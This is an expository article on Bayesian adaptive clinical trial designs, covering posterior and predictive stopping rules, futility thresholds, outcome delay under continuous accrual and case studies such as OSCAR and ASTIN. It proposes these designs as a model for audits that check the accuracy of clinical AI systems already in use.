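# Bayesian adaptive trials with continuous accrual as a model for monitoring clinical AI

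## What do a Bayesian adaptive trial and an audit of clinical AI have in common?

A Bayesian adaptive trial is a medical experiment in which investigators analyse results while patients are still enrolling, and change the experiment according to rules written before it began. Statisticians developed such trials to test drugs and medical devices. In an audit of clinical AI, experts check a sample of the output from a system that a hospital or disease registry already uses on patients' records, to see whether it is accurate enough to keep using. Both require people to estimate an unknown success rate from results that arrive slowly and take effort to obtain.

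### A clinical trial in its simplest form

The British Medical Research Council's trial of streptomycin, published in 1948, has all the basic parts of a clinical trial and few complications. Streptomycin was a new antibiotic in short supply. Patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered without it, so a doctor who gave the drug and saw a patient improve learned little about whether it worked. According to the James Lind Library's *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that in these circumstances it would be unethical not to compare the drug with the standard treatment, bed rest.

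The investigators enrolled only patients aged 15 to 30 with acute, progressive disease in both lungs. (Trialists call the enrolment of patients over time accrual.) They assigned each patient at random to one of two arms, or treatment groups. According to The Clinical Times, 55 patients had streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 had bed rest alone. Hospitals received the assignments in envelopes and opened each one only after formally admitting the patient. Randomisation matters because doctors who could choose might have given the scarce drug to the patients they thought most likely to live, or to the sickest, and the arms would then have differed before treatment began.

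An endpoint is the outcome investigators use to compare the arms, and follow-up is the period during which they watch for it. Six months after the start, 7% of the streptomycin arm had died (about 4 of 55 patients), compared with 27% of the other arm (about 14 of 52). If the drug had no effect and the same 18 patients would have died in either arm, random assignment would put four or fewer of them in the streptomycin arm about 6 times in 1,000.

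Unlike that figure, which describes one result, a Type I error rate describes a trial's design before any result exists. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, defines it as the probability that a trial will find a therapy effective when it is not. Investigators usually hold it to 5% or less. Power is the probability that the trial will detect a real effect of a stated size. It rises with the number of patients and falls as their outcomes become more variable. Missing a real effect is a Type II error.

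### Trials that change course by plan

In a traditional trial, the investigators design the study, carry it out as designed, and analyse the data at the end. In an adaptive trial, they also review the results at one or more scheduled points during the trial, and may then alter it in ways they specified beforehand (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*). Each scheduled review is called an interim analysis, or a look.

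One example is CARISA, a trial of the angina drug ranolazine, whose endpoint was how long patients could exercise on a treadmill. The investigators calculated that they needed 462 patients for 90% power, and planned for 577 to allow for dropouts. Once 231 patients had completed twelve weeks of follow-up, the investigators checked how much the exercise times varied, without looking at who had received which treatment. The times varied far more than expected, so they raised the target by 40%, to 810. If they had kept the original target, they might well have missed the benefit they eventually found.

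A leukaemia trial that Pallmann and colleagues also describe went further, using patients' outcomes to adjust the chances of assignment to each treatment. It compared a standard drug combination with two new ones in elderly patients, and the endpoint was complete remission within 50 days without very severe side effects. The chances were equal at first, then shifted towards the arms that were doing well. After 24 patients, the chance of assignment to one new combination had dropped to just over 7%, and the investigators closed that arm. After 34 patients, the chance for the other new combination had dropped to 4%, and they stopped the whole trial, which they had planned for up to 75 patients. The standard treatment had succeeded in 10 of 18 patients, and the new ones in 3 of 11 and 0 of 5.

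A trial is adaptive if its investigators committed in advance to the changes they might make midway. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) circulated for comment, reserves the term for modifications that the protocol set out before the trial began. A change that a safety committee proposes after an unexpected result does not qualify. The term is restricted in this way because investigators who enlarge a trial in response to a promising early effect, and then analyse the data as if they had never looked, can more than double their Type I error rate.

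The terms "Bayesian" and "adaptive" often appear together, but *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Giovagnoli, 2021) points out that the two approaches developed independently and that each can be used without the other. An adaptive trial can use only conventional statistics, and a trial of fixed size can end in a Bayesian analysis. The approaches suit each other because both use data as the data accumulate. Investigators use the Bayesian analysis to work out what they should believe so far and the adaptive design to decide what to do next.

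### Bayes' rule for a success rate

The closed arm of the leukaemia trial raises an obvious worry. It had treated five patients. How much can anyone conclude from five failures?

Bayes' rule gives a way to answer. The investigator begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is known about the success rate before the new data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior, the distribution afterwards. Write p for the true success rate. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which weights each possible value of p between 0 and 1 in proportion to

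p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

and has the mean a/(a+b). If n patients have been treated and x of them did well, the probability of that outcome for a given p is proportional to

p^x × (1−p)^(n−x).

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of the prior and the likelihood. The exponents add, so the product has the same form as the prior, and the posterior is Beta(a+x, b+n−x). In practice, one adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b.

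The prior Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After five failures and no successes, it becomes Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 1/7, or 14%. The probability that the true rate is above 50% is then (1/2)^6, about 1.6%, but the probability that it is above 30% is still 12%. So five patients were enough to show that the combination was unlikely to match a standard treatment that was working in more than half of cases, but its actual success rate remained very uncertain.

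Sambucini's *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* (2021) shows how to build a prior from a best guess and a "prior sample size", the number of patients the guess is worth. An investigator who expects a 90% success rate and gives that guess the weight of ten patients sets a to 9 and b to 1. If the guess had the weight of a thousand patients, a few dozen new results would hardly change the estimate. An investigator could therefore settle the conclusion in advance by choosing a confident enough prior, which is one reason regulators want to see the choice early. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) asks companies to specify the prior in the protocol, justify it, and explain how much it influences the results.

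### Clinical AI and the experts who check it

A clinical AI system uses information about a patient to produce an output for staff. A risk score uses age, blood results and medical history to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. An image reader marks suspicious areas on a scan. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can sort written reports, for example by identifying pathology reports that describe a cancer a registry must record. A success rate suits sorting best, since each report is sorted either correctly or incorrectly. A risk score is harder to judge this way, because if a patient given a 20% risk stays well, that does not show that the score was wrong.

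Developers measure a system's accuracy before deployment on a test set, a collection of records with known answers that they kept out of training. Accuracy in daily use may be lower. The test set may have contained a different mix of cases from those that arrive in practice, in which case accuracy is lower from the first day. Or the system may start well and get worse because of changes that statisticians call drift, such as a laboratory changing its report template or a hospital beginning to admit a different kind of patient. In *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024) report a model that recognised reportable tumours with 98% accuracy on its test set and 85% in use.

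An institution finds this out through an audit. Expert reviewers read a random sample of the records the system handles, without seeing the system's answers, which could influence them. Their reading is the reference standard, meaning it is treated as correct, and the system's estimated accuracy is the share of sampled records on which it agrees with them. Reviewers also make mistakes, which limits what an audit can measure. If they misread 2% of the records, a flawless system will score 98%.

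An audit also changes which kind of error is more serious. EUPATI's *Statistics in clinical trials*, a European guide for patients, treats the Type I error as more serious because it puts people on a treatment that does not work, while a Type II error merely wastes good research. When experts monitor a system already in use, a Type I error is a false alarm, which takes up staff time and perhaps reduces trust in the system. A Type II error is a missed failure, which leaves patients exposed to the problem. An auditor who copied the customary 5% limit on Type I errors without considering power would therefore be guarding mainly against the less serious error.

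### Evidence that arrives a little at a time

In both kinds of study, evidence arrives gradually and takes effort to collect. Each result in a trial requires a patient and a period of follow-up, while each result in an audit takes up part of the working day of an expert who usually has other duties. Precise estimates also require many results. If a system is right on 90 of 100 sampled records, its true accuracy is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, and reviewers would have to read 400 records in total to halve that margin.

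Meanwhile the treatment or the system stays in use. If a model sorts 1,000 reports a month and its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, it makes 100 more errors a month. An institution that analyses its audit only once a year could let 1,200 extra errors through before the next analysis.

Trialists disagree about how to weigh the welfare of patients in a trial against the knowledge it produces. Giovagnoli takes the usual position that a trial's main goal is knowledge, not healthcare, but allows that a design may give weight to both. Berry, who has argued for Bayesian trials since the 1970s, thinks that treating patients well during a trial matters as much as treating later patients well. To support this view, he supposes that a doctor has four patients and two treatments about which nothing is known. A doctor who ignores the results as they come in will succeed half the time on average, but one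 who uses earlier outcomes to choose each treatment can reach 5/9, or 56%. With 100 patients the figure is 65%, close to the 67% achievable by a doctor who knew from the start which treatment was better. Berry's view suits audits well, whether or not it is right for drug trials, because a hospital audits its AI system mainly to protect the patients whose records are passing through it now, and general knowledge is a by-product.

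Acting early also has a drawback, which the beta distribution shows. Suppose a hospital has set a performance floor of 90%, the lowest accuracy at which it will let a system run unchanged. It expects the system to be about 90% accurate and gives that expectation the same weight as ten reviewed records. Reviewers then check 20 records a month. The system is right on 17 in the first month and 15 in the second.

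| Evidence so far | Distribution for accuracy | Mean | Probability that accuracy is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 39% |
| 17 of 20 right | Beta(26, 4) | 87% | 67% |
| 32 of 40 right | Beta(41, 9) | 82% | 95% |

If the hospital withdraws the system after one month, it has a one-in-three risk of withdrawing a sound one. If it waits for the second month, it can be much surer, but the system will have processed another month of reports. Designers of Bayesian trials have studied this choice for decades, so their rules might help auditors. The arithmetic assumes that the system had the same accuracy in both months.

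In 2024, Gondara and colleagues, who audit language models at the British Columbia Cancer Registry, likened their auditing scheme to a Bayesian trial with continuous accrual, in which investigators keep enrolling patients while they collect and analyse earlier patients' results. Their scheme divides a year's audit into twelve monthly batches.

The comparison could fail in three places. First, patients enter a trial by meeting its criteria and agreeing to take part, whereas an auditor draws records from a file and can't see errors in records that never reach it. Second, the drug stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI system's accuracy can change from one batch to the next. Third, investigators who stop a trial enrol no more patients, but a registry that switches off its language model still has reports to sort, and that work would fall to the experts whose time was already too scarce.

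## How does a Bayesian trial decide at an interim analysis?

At each interim analysis, the investigators calculate a probability from the results so far and compare it with a decision threshold they chose when they designed the trial. If the probability has passed the threshold, they stop the trial or change it as planned. Otherwise, they keep enrolling. Designs differ mainly in which probability they use. A posterior rule uses the probability that the treatment works, while a predictive rule uses the probability that the completed trial will count as a success. The predictive probability can be very low even for a treatment that probably works.

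### Posterior rules

The hospital that checked 20 records a month could have used a posterior rule, such as withdrawing its AI system once there was more than a 90% probability that the system's accuracy was below 90%. It would have kept the system after the first month, when that probability was 67%, and withdrawn it after the second, when the probability was 95%.

*Bayesian adaptive clinical trial designs for respiratory medicine* (Ryan, Couturier and Heritier, 2022) describes CATALYST, a trial that compared two drugs, namilumab and infliximab, with usual care in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The endpoint was a blood marker of inflammation. The investigators analyzed the results after every 20 patients per arm. They could stop for success if a drug had at least a 90% probability of being better than usual care, and could drop a drug if that probability was below 50%. They dropped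 infliximab after an interim analysis put its probability at 21%.

A 90% threshold is lenient by the standards of medical research. But CATALYST was a proof-of-concept trial, and a drug that succeeds in one normally has to pass a larger trial before doctors adopt it, so later testing would probably have exposed a mistaken success.

Investigators can also require a minimum benefit, because in a large enough trial even a trivial improvement will have a 99% probability of being real. For example, one rule in the 2022 review by Ryan and colleagues requires a 99% probability that the treatment cuts the risk by at least a tenth.

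### Predictive rules

Unlike a posterior rule, a predictive rule depends on how many patients are still to come. The investigators calculate the probability of each result those patients could produce, then add up the probabilities of the results that would make the trial a success.

Suppose x of the first n patients have responded to a treatment and m patients are still to come. If the investigators knew the true response rate p, the probability that y of the m patients will respond would be

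C(m, y) × p^y × (1−p)^(m−y),

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to pick y patients out of m. They do not know p, so they average this expression over all its possible values, giving each value the weight it has in the posterior, Beta(a+x, b+n−x). The average is the beta-binomial formula:

P(y) = C(m, y) × B(a+x+y, b+n−x+m−y) / B(a+x, b+n−x)

Here B is the beta function. For whole numbers, B(r, s) = (r−1)! × (s−1)! / (r+s−1)!. The predictive probability of success is then

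Σ I(y) × P(y), summed from y = 0 to y = m,

where I(y) is 1 if x+y responses in total would make the trial a success, and 0 if they would not. For a trial with two arms, Broglio, Connor and Berry (2014), in *Not Too Big, Not Too Small*, take the same sum over every possible pair of future results, one for each arm.

### A trial of 40 patients

Suppose a new drug is worth pursuing only if more than 30% of patients respond to it. Investigators plan to give it to at most 40 patients, with no comparison arm. They start from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), on the response rate. They will call the trial a success if, at the end, there is at least a 95% probability that the response rate is above 30%. They look at the results after 20 patients, when 9 have responded.

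With x responses among 40 patients, the final posterior will be Beta(1+x, 41−x). The probability that the response rate is above 30% is 92.1% if x is 16 and 95.9% if x is 17. The trial therefore needs at least 17 responses, so at least 8 of the remaining 20 patients must respond.

The posterior at the interim analysis is Beta(10, 12), which gives a 93.2% probability that the rate is above 30%. This is just below 95%, so investigators using a posterior rule with that threshold would not stop the trial.

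The predictive probability is the chance of 8 or more responses among the next 20 patients. The chance of exactly 8 is C(20, 8) × B(18, 24) / B(10, 12), or 12.2%. The chance of exactly 9 is 12.7%, of exactly 10 is 12.1%, and of 11 or more is 32.1%. The total is 69%. So although the drug is 93% likely to be good enough, the trial has a 31% chance of failing to show it.

Skipping the averaging and assuming that the true rate is 45%, the rate so far, would overstate the chance of success as 75%, because the calculation would ignore the possibility that the first 20 patients were a lucky group. The same shortcut can also understate the chance of success. In an example from Connor's course slides, *Bayesian Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, 28 of 50 patients have responded and the trial needs 31 of the next 50 to respond. Assuming a true rate of 56% gives a 24% chance of success, while the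 beta-binomial formula gives 30%, since the true rate might well be higher than 56%.

The table shows how the two probabilities in the 40-patient trial would have differed with other results at the look.

| Responses in the first 20 patients | Probability that the rate is above 30% | Responses needed from the next 20 | Probability that the trial succeeds at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55% | 11 | 8% |
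| 7 | 72% | 10 | 22% |
| 8 | 85% | 9 | 45% |
| 9 | 93% | 8 | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 7 | 87% |

With 10 responses, investigators using the posterior rule would stop and declare success. If they enrolled the other 20 patients anyway, the trial would have a 13% chance of ending below the threshold for success. With 6 responses, the drug is still slightly more likely than not to be good enough, but the trial has little chance of proving it.

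The gap between the two probabilities depends on how much of the trial is left. In another of Connor's examples, a trial of 100 patients needs 59 responses to show that the response rate is above 50%. Suppose 12 of the first 20 patients respond, then 28 of the first 50, then 41 of the first 75. The probability that the rate is above 50% barely changes, from 81% to 80% to 79%. But the predictive probability falls from 54% to 30% to 9%, because fewer patients remain to provide the responses still needed.

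### Stopping for futility

Investigators stop a trial for futility when it has little chance of reaching its goal, which they usually judge by a predictive probability. With a 10% futility threshold, the investigators in the 40-patient trial would have stopped if they had seen 6 or fewer responses.

A finding of futility is about the trial and provides little direct evidence about the treatment. A drug with 6 responses in 20 patients might prove effective in a larger trial than the investigators can afford. They stop because giving the drug to another 20 patients would probably not settle the question, and because the money could go to a more promising drug.

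A higher futility threshold stops more failing trials early, but also some that would have succeeded. Connor simulated a trial of up to 300 patients in which the true response rates were 60% in the control arm and 75% in the treatment arm. Raising the futility threshold from 5% to 10% increased the share of trials stopped for futility from 11.6% to 14.8%. Power fell only from 79.1% to 78.1%, which suggests that most of the extra trials stopped would have failed anyway.

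A predictive probability requires a planned end, because it predicts the final result. A year-long audit in twelve monthly batches has one, so in month eight its auditors could calculate whether the last four batches had any real chance of changing the verdict, and perhaps save the expert reviewers' time. A hospital that intends to monitor a system for as long as it runs has no planned end, so it would have to rely on posterior rules or set an artificial year-end.

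When outcomes are available within hours or days, Broglio and colleagues suggest using posterior probabilities to decide whether to stop for success and predictive probabilities to decide whether to stop for futility. (When outcomes take months, investigators also have to predict the results of patients already enrolled.) This arrangement suits audits, because a record's result is available as soon as an expert has read it.

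### Two trials that stopped early

CALGB 49907 tested whether older women with early breast cancer could take capecitabine instead of standard chemotherapy without doing worse. Berry, who designed the trial, reports that its sponsor, the US National Cancer Institute, insisted on at least 1,800 patients. Berry expected that enrolling and following so many patients in this age group would take at least 15 years, and that by then nobody might care about the answer. Berry and the institute compromised on a maximum of 1,800, with interim analyses after 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 patients. At each analysis, the statisticians would calculate the probability that the patients already enrolled would be enough to answer the question after further follow-up. If that probability was at least 80%, enrolment would stop.

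The trial stopped enrolling at the first interim analysis, with 633 patients. After another 16 months of follow-up, it was clear to the investigators that capecitabine could not replace standard chemotherapy. The trial's published abstract, which Berry quotes, confirms the Bayesian design and the range of 600 to 1,800 patients, but the 80% threshold comes from Berry's own account.

By that account, the rule predicted whether the trial would give a meaningful answer, whichever treatment that answer favoured. The same approach would suit an auditor who has no stake in the result and wants to know whether a system is above or below its performance floor.

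ThermoCool AF compared catheter ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue, with drugs for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The first interim analysis came after 150 patients, out of a maximum of 230. According to Berry, enrolment was to stop if the predictive probability of success was above 98%, and the company could claim success immediately if it was above 99%. The probability was 99.9%, which met both thresholds.

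The published reports agree with this account on the points they cover. The American College of Cardiology's *ThermoCool AF* (2010) also places the decision after the first 150 patients and gives a final total of 167. The trial paper by Wilber, Pappone and colleagues, *Comparison of antiarrhythmic drug therapy and radiofrequency catheter ablation*, describes the study as Bayesian and gives the same total, although its abstract does not mention the thresholds. After nine months, 66% of the catheter group were free of treatment failure, compared with 16% of the drug group, a gap wide enough that predicting success was not a borderline decision. Obradovich and Fornell (2009), writing in the month the FDA approved the catheter for this use, gave slightly different figures, 62.7% and 17.2%. (Berry dates the approval to 2008.)

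Both trials ended with more patients than planned for the interim analysis, 633 instead of 600 and 167 instead of 150. Broglio and colleagues advise against pausing enrolment during an interim analysis, and explain that a trial may therefore end with slightly more patients than it had when it crossed its threshold.

The thresholds also reflect the consequences of stopping too early. CALGB 49907 used an 80% threshold, which allowed up to a one-in-five risk of ending without a clear answer in return for avoiding years of enrolment. The ThermoCool company needed a successful trial to get its catheter approved, so it had good reason to demand near certainty. A higher threshold need not add many patients. In one set of Connor's simulations, raising the success threshold from 90% to 95% increased the average trial size only from 183 patients to 186. The share of trials that stopped for predicted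 success and then failed fell from 1.3% to 0.1%.

### Choosing when to look and where to set the thresholds

No formula gives the right timing or thresholds for interim analyses, so designers usually propose several versions of a trial, simulate each one thousands of times, and choose between them. *Using Bayesian adaptive designs to improve phase III trials* (Ryan, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) did this for OSCAR, a completed British trial in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. OSCAR compared ordinary mechanical ventilation with high-frequency oscillatory ventilation. Its investigators planned for 1,006 patients, enough for 80% power to detect a fall in 30-day mortality from 45% to 36%.

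The statistician who built the new designs and the two clinical academics who set the practical limits had not seen OSCAR's results. The academics thought that stopping for success with fewer than half of the planned patients would not convince other doctors, and that more than three interim analyses would be too much work.

Within those limits, the team tried various thresholds and kept those that gave about the same power as the original design and a Type I error rate of about 2.5%. A trial could stop for success at its first opportunity if the predictive probability was above 99%, and at the next if it was above 98%. The futility threshold was 5% at the first look, 10% at the second and 15% at the third, in designs that had one. The rules were strictest early on, when chance most affects the results. At the end of the trial, success required a posterior probability above 97.5% that the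 new ventilation reduced deaths.

The team then simulated each design 10,000 times under several assumptions about the true conditions. The simulations showed the design's operating characteristics, meaning how often it leads to right and wrong conclusions, and how fast.

| Looks after this many patients | Average size if the new ventilation makes no difference | Average size if deaths fall from 45% to 36% | Power | Average size if deaths rise from 45% to 50% |
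|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,006 | 1,006 | 82% | 1,006 |
| 250, 500, 750 | 519 | 730 | 78% | 367 |
| 335, 670 | 664 | 828 | 81% | 555 |
| 335, 500, 670 | 564 | 741 | 79% | 454 |
| 503, 755 | 712 | 812 | 81% | 645 |
| 503, 755, 880 | 702 | 792 | 80% | 644 |

The two clinicians independently chose the design with interim analyses at 503 and 755 patients. It had the highest power of the adaptive designs, and they liked its timing.

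The last column might matter most to someone auditing a system in daily use. If the new ventilation had been killing patients, the design with a first look at 250 patients would have stopped after an average of 367, compared with 645 for the design the clinicians chose. Their choice made sense for a trial meant to persuade other doctors that a treatment works. An auditor mainly worried about a failing system would probably accept a few points less power to detect the failure sooner.

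Ryan and colleagues also applied their designs to the patients OSCAR had enrolled. The real trial had no futility rule, and it ended with 795 patients and almost identical death rates, 41.7% with the new ventilation and 41.1% without. In the design with looks at 335 and 670 patients, the new ventilation had an 82% probability of being better at the first look, and a 40% predictive probability of success. By the second look these had fallen to 65% and 1.3%, and the trial would have stopped for futility. The new ventilation was still more likely than not to be better, but enrolling another 336 patients was very unlikely to meet the trial's criterion for success.

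Stopping there would have meant enrolling 125 fewer patients than the real trial did, saving roughly £425,000 at OSCAR's cost of £3,402 per patient. There would also have been 57 fewer deaths in the trial, but the patients left out would have faced about the same risk of death outside it, because the two treatments had similar death rates.

The saving also does not show that Bayesian rules are better than conventional ones. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that conventional stopping rules might have done as well, and that their designs might have shown no advantage if OSCAR had allowed stopping for futility. The main advantage they saw in the Bayesian rules was that doctors would find them easier to interpret.

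Thresholds also depend on how many ways a trial can succeed. In their 2022 review, Ryan and colleagues designed a trial comparing two kinds of breathing support with standard oxygen, in patients whose lungs had filled with fluid because of heart failure. The first look came once 750 patients had completed seven days of follow-up, and another came after every 250 more, up to 1,500. The trial would succeed if either kind of support proved better than oxygen. Because this gave it two chances to succeed by luck, the final threshold was 98.75%, compared with 97.5% in the OSCAR designs.

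### Why the rules have to come first

The 40-patient trial shows how easily investigators could get the answer they wanted if they chose the rules after seeing the data. With 9 responses in 20 patients, the probability that the drug was good enough was 93.2%, and the threshold was 95%. An investigator who wanted to stop could decide that 93% was enough. They could also argue for a slightly more optimistic prior, Beta(2, 1), which is equivalent to adding one imaginary patient who responded and would raise the probability to 96.1%. Or they could wait for one more patient and run the analysis only if that patient responded, which would give the same 96.1%.

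Each of these choices might be reasonable if investigators made it in advance, but making it afterwards gives the treatment an extra chance of passing that the stated threshold doesn't account for. Giovagnoli warns that haphazard changes can lead investigators to miscalculate how uncertain their estimates are, and notes that some published trials described as adaptive made such ad hoc adjustments.

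An informative prior can reduce the number of responses a trial needs. In Connor's 100-patient example, the trial needs 59 responses if it starts from a uniform prior, but only 55 if the investigators count an earlier trial in which 9 of 10 patients responded. If the true response rate is only 50%, chance alone will produce 59 or more responses 4.4% of the time, and 55 or more 18.4% of the time. The designers could restore the lower error rate by raising the threshold from 95% to 99%, but the trial would then need 59 responses again, which would cancel the advantage of counting the earlier trial.

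In some designs, the prior affects only the decision to stop enrolment. Broglio and colleagues use the prior to predict missing outcomes and then analyse the completed trial with a conventional test, which ignores it. An overoptimistic prior can't directly produce a false success in such a trial, but it can make the investigators stop enrolment with too few patients for the trial to pass the final test.

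Simulations also depend on fixed rules. Ryan and colleagues calculated error rates and power assuming that a trial would always stop when it crossed a threshold. A committee that overrides the rules whenever it has doubts is running a different design, and nobody has calculated that design's error rates. The same would be true of a hospital that kept its AI system running after an alarm because the result looked like bad luck.

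ThermoCool AF adopted its interim rules after enrolment had begun, so it is debatable whether they were set early enough. The trial began enrolling in 2004 under a different design. Enrolment was slow, and the company approached Berry's consulting firm, which recommended adding Bayesian interim analyses and negotiated them with the FDA for several months while patients continued to join. A strict definition of an adaptive trial would exclude a change made at that stage. In Berry's account, though, the design was changed because enrolment was slow, and the thresholds were in place before the first planned analysis. If nobody used the patients' outcomes to choose those thresholds, the late change gave the catheter no unfair advantage. But the trial was unblinded, so doctors knew who had received which treatment and could see how their own patients were doing. An outsider would therefore find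 it harder to verify that outcomes played no part than if the thresholds had been set before the first patient enrolled.

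## What changes when enrolment continues while results are still arriving?

In the 40-patient example, the investigators knew the outcomes of all of the first 20 patients at the interim look. In most real trials, some outcomes would still be missing, because they take weeks or months to appear and, under continuous accrual, new patients join in the meantime. Investigators can instead pause enrolment when they reach the number of patients planned for the look, wait for the remaining results, and resume only if the analysis supports it.

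Pausing lets investigators use every earlier result before they treat anyone else, but it slows trials and means turning patients away. Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs*, illustrate this with a cancer trial that treats patients in groups of three and watches each group for 28 days before choosing the next dose. Three more eligible patients arrive during the first wait, and the investigators have to refuse them, even though the trial may be the last treatment option for many such patients.

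### How many patients are waiting

If enrolment doesn't pause, the number of patients still waiting for results at an interim analysis is roughly the enrolment rate multiplied by the time from enrolment to result. At 20 patients a month, about 20 are waiting if results take 1 month, and about 120 if they take 6 months.

Suppose the investigators plan to enrol at most 240 patients at this rate, and to look at the data when 60, 120 and 180 of them have results.

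| Patients with results | Patients enrolled, 1-month outcome | Patients enrolled, 6-month outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 180 |
| 120 | 140 | 240 |
| 180 | 200 | 240 |

If the treatment is useless and the investigators stop at the first look, they avoid enrolling 160 patients when the outcome is measured at 1 month, but only 60 when it is measured at 6 months. With the 6-month outcome, stopping at the second look spares nobody, because enrolment has just finished. Pausing enrolment to wait for results would avoid this, but three six-month pauses would extend enrolment from 12 months to 30 if the trial ran to its full size.

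Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*, calculated how much such delays reduce the benefit of interim analyses. They measured the benefit as the average reduction in the number of patients needed, compared with a trial that analyses its data only once. With steady enrolment over 24 months, a 2-month delay removed 21% to 34% of this benefit, depending on the number of analyses. Delays longer than a quarter of the enrolment period removed at least half of it. The designs they studied used conventional statistics, but the number of enrolled patients still awaiting results at an interim analysis doesn't depend on which statistics the investigators use.

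Interim analyses can make a trial larger. Mukherjee and colleagues examined a schizophrenia trial that planned to recruit 220 patients in seven months and measure the outcome at 24 weeks. The trial's registration did not say how many analyses it would have, so they assumed three, the first after 74 patients. By the time those patients had results, the investigators would have recruited the other 146. A trial with a single analysis would have needed 214 patients.

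Even so, the interim analyses would probably have saved time. Investigators who stop a trial early don't have to wait for the last patients' results, so on average a trial with interim analyses finishes sooner than one with a single analysis. A company trying to reach the market quickly might therefore want interim analyses even if they don't reduce the number of patients enrolled.

Fast enrolment can reduce a trial's efficiency just as a slow outcome does. Mukherjee and Wason (2026), in *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput*, simulated platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and add new treatments as old ones finish. When none of the treatments worked and results were immediate, investigators could evaluate about 17 treatments per 1,000 patients. With 10 patients a month and an 18-month delay, the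 figure fell to 11.5. It was the same with 30 patients a month and a 6-month delay, as expected, because 180 patients join during the delay in both cases. With only 2 patients a month and an 18-month delay, it was 15.4.

The delay in auditing clinical AI depends on the task. For a language model that sorts pathology reports, the delay comes mostly from the reviewers' backlog. If the model sorts 1,000 reports a month and reviewers take six weeks to return a batch, it will have sorted another 1,500 before anyone can act on their findings. A system that predicts whether cancer will return within five years is much harder to audit, because some outcomes won't be known for five years. Auditors can't protect patients by pausing their sampling, because the system keeps running.

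### ASTIN

ASTIN, a stroke trial run by the drug company Pfizer, shows that continuous learning can work well but that fast enrolment can undo much of the benefit. It tested UK-279,276, a drug that had reduced brain damage in rats. *Acute Stroke Therapy by Inhibition of Neutrophils (ASTIN)*, by Krams, Lees and colleagues, reports that patients received one of 15 doses, from 10 to 120 mg, or a placebo, within six hours of their first symptoms. The endpoint was improvement after 90 days on the Scandinavian Stroke Scale, which runs from 0 for a comatose patient to 58 for one with no gross neurological deficit. The investigators hoped for an average improvement at least 3 points greater than with placebo.

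*The Past Is the Future* (Krams, Lees and Berry, 2005) describes a trial designed to find the smallest dose that gave at least 95% of a drug's maximum effect. A conventional trial with 16 equal groups would have been enormous, so a computer program concentrated patients on the most informative doses. Staff entered each patient's scores as they became available. The program predicted the 90-day score of every patient who had not yet reached day 90, re-estimated the effect of each dose, and used that estimate to choose the next patient's dose. Every day, it also recommended whether to continue. If no dose had more than a 10% chance of achieving a 3-point benefit, it would recommend stopping for futility. If the best dose had more than a 90% chance, it would recommend moving to a confirmatory trial. An independent committee reviewed its recommendations.

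The predictions were initially based on data from the Copenhagen Stroke Study, an earlier study of recovery from stroke. In those data, a patient's score on admission predicted their final score only weakly, but scores after one, four and eight weeks predicted it increasingly well. The ASTIN investigators likewise used weekly scores to predict final scores, and updated the model with their own patients' results.

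According to Berry, who helped design the trial, the program began by assigning patients to low doses and placebo. When these doses showed no apparent effect, it moved to higher ones, until it was assigning patients only to the highest doses and placebo. The protocol did not allow the investigators to stop for futility until 500 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, and by then they had randomised 966. The drug had no effect, and the trial ended before reaching its maximum of 1,300 patients.

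In *Panel discussion of case study 3* (Walton, Simon and colleagues, 2005), Michael Krams, who led the trial, called the speed of recruitment "a major flaw". Krams said a colleague's analyses had shown that recruiting half as many patients over the same period would have led to very similar conclusions. Patients were still joining long after the independent committee had realised that the drug would not succeed.

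It isn't clear how much fast recruitment and the 500-patient rule each contributed to the delay in recognising futility. Frank Rockhold, a statistician at GlaxoSmithKline, thought that trial sponsors watching the data would have recognised it long before, however fast patients were enrolling. The rule also made too little use of the weekly scores, because it counted only patients who had reached day 90. Slower recruitment would have helped in either case, but Rockhold doubted that anyone could persuade a company to accept it. Another panellist, Gary Koch, suggested opening a few centres first, learning from their 150 to 250 patients, and then recruiting quickly. That would slow enrolment when the investigators knew least, without interrupting it.

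### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

ASTIN's method of predicting late outcomes is useful in any trial where early measurements are informative. Berry also used it in trials of spinal implants, for which the FDA required 24 months of follow-up. The investigators measured patients at 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 months and used these measurements to predict the results of patients who had not yet reached 24 months.

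As a simplified example, suppose that 80% of patients who are doing well at 6 months are successes at 24 months, compared with 30% of the others. If 50 patients have reached 6 months and 40 of them are doing well, the expected number of successes is 40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3, or 35. This estimate is much better than knowing nothing about the 50 patients, but not as good as having their 24-month results, because chance alone could easily make the number 31 or 39, and the 80% and 30% are themselves estimates. A proper Bayesian analysis includes both kinds of uncertainty.

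Berry argues that nothing is lost if the early and late results are unrelated, because the model estimates their relationship from the data. This argument is reasonable once enough patients have completed follow-up. Before then, the model depends on assumptions or old data, and Krams regretted that the old data used in ASTIN came from a single centre a decade earlier.

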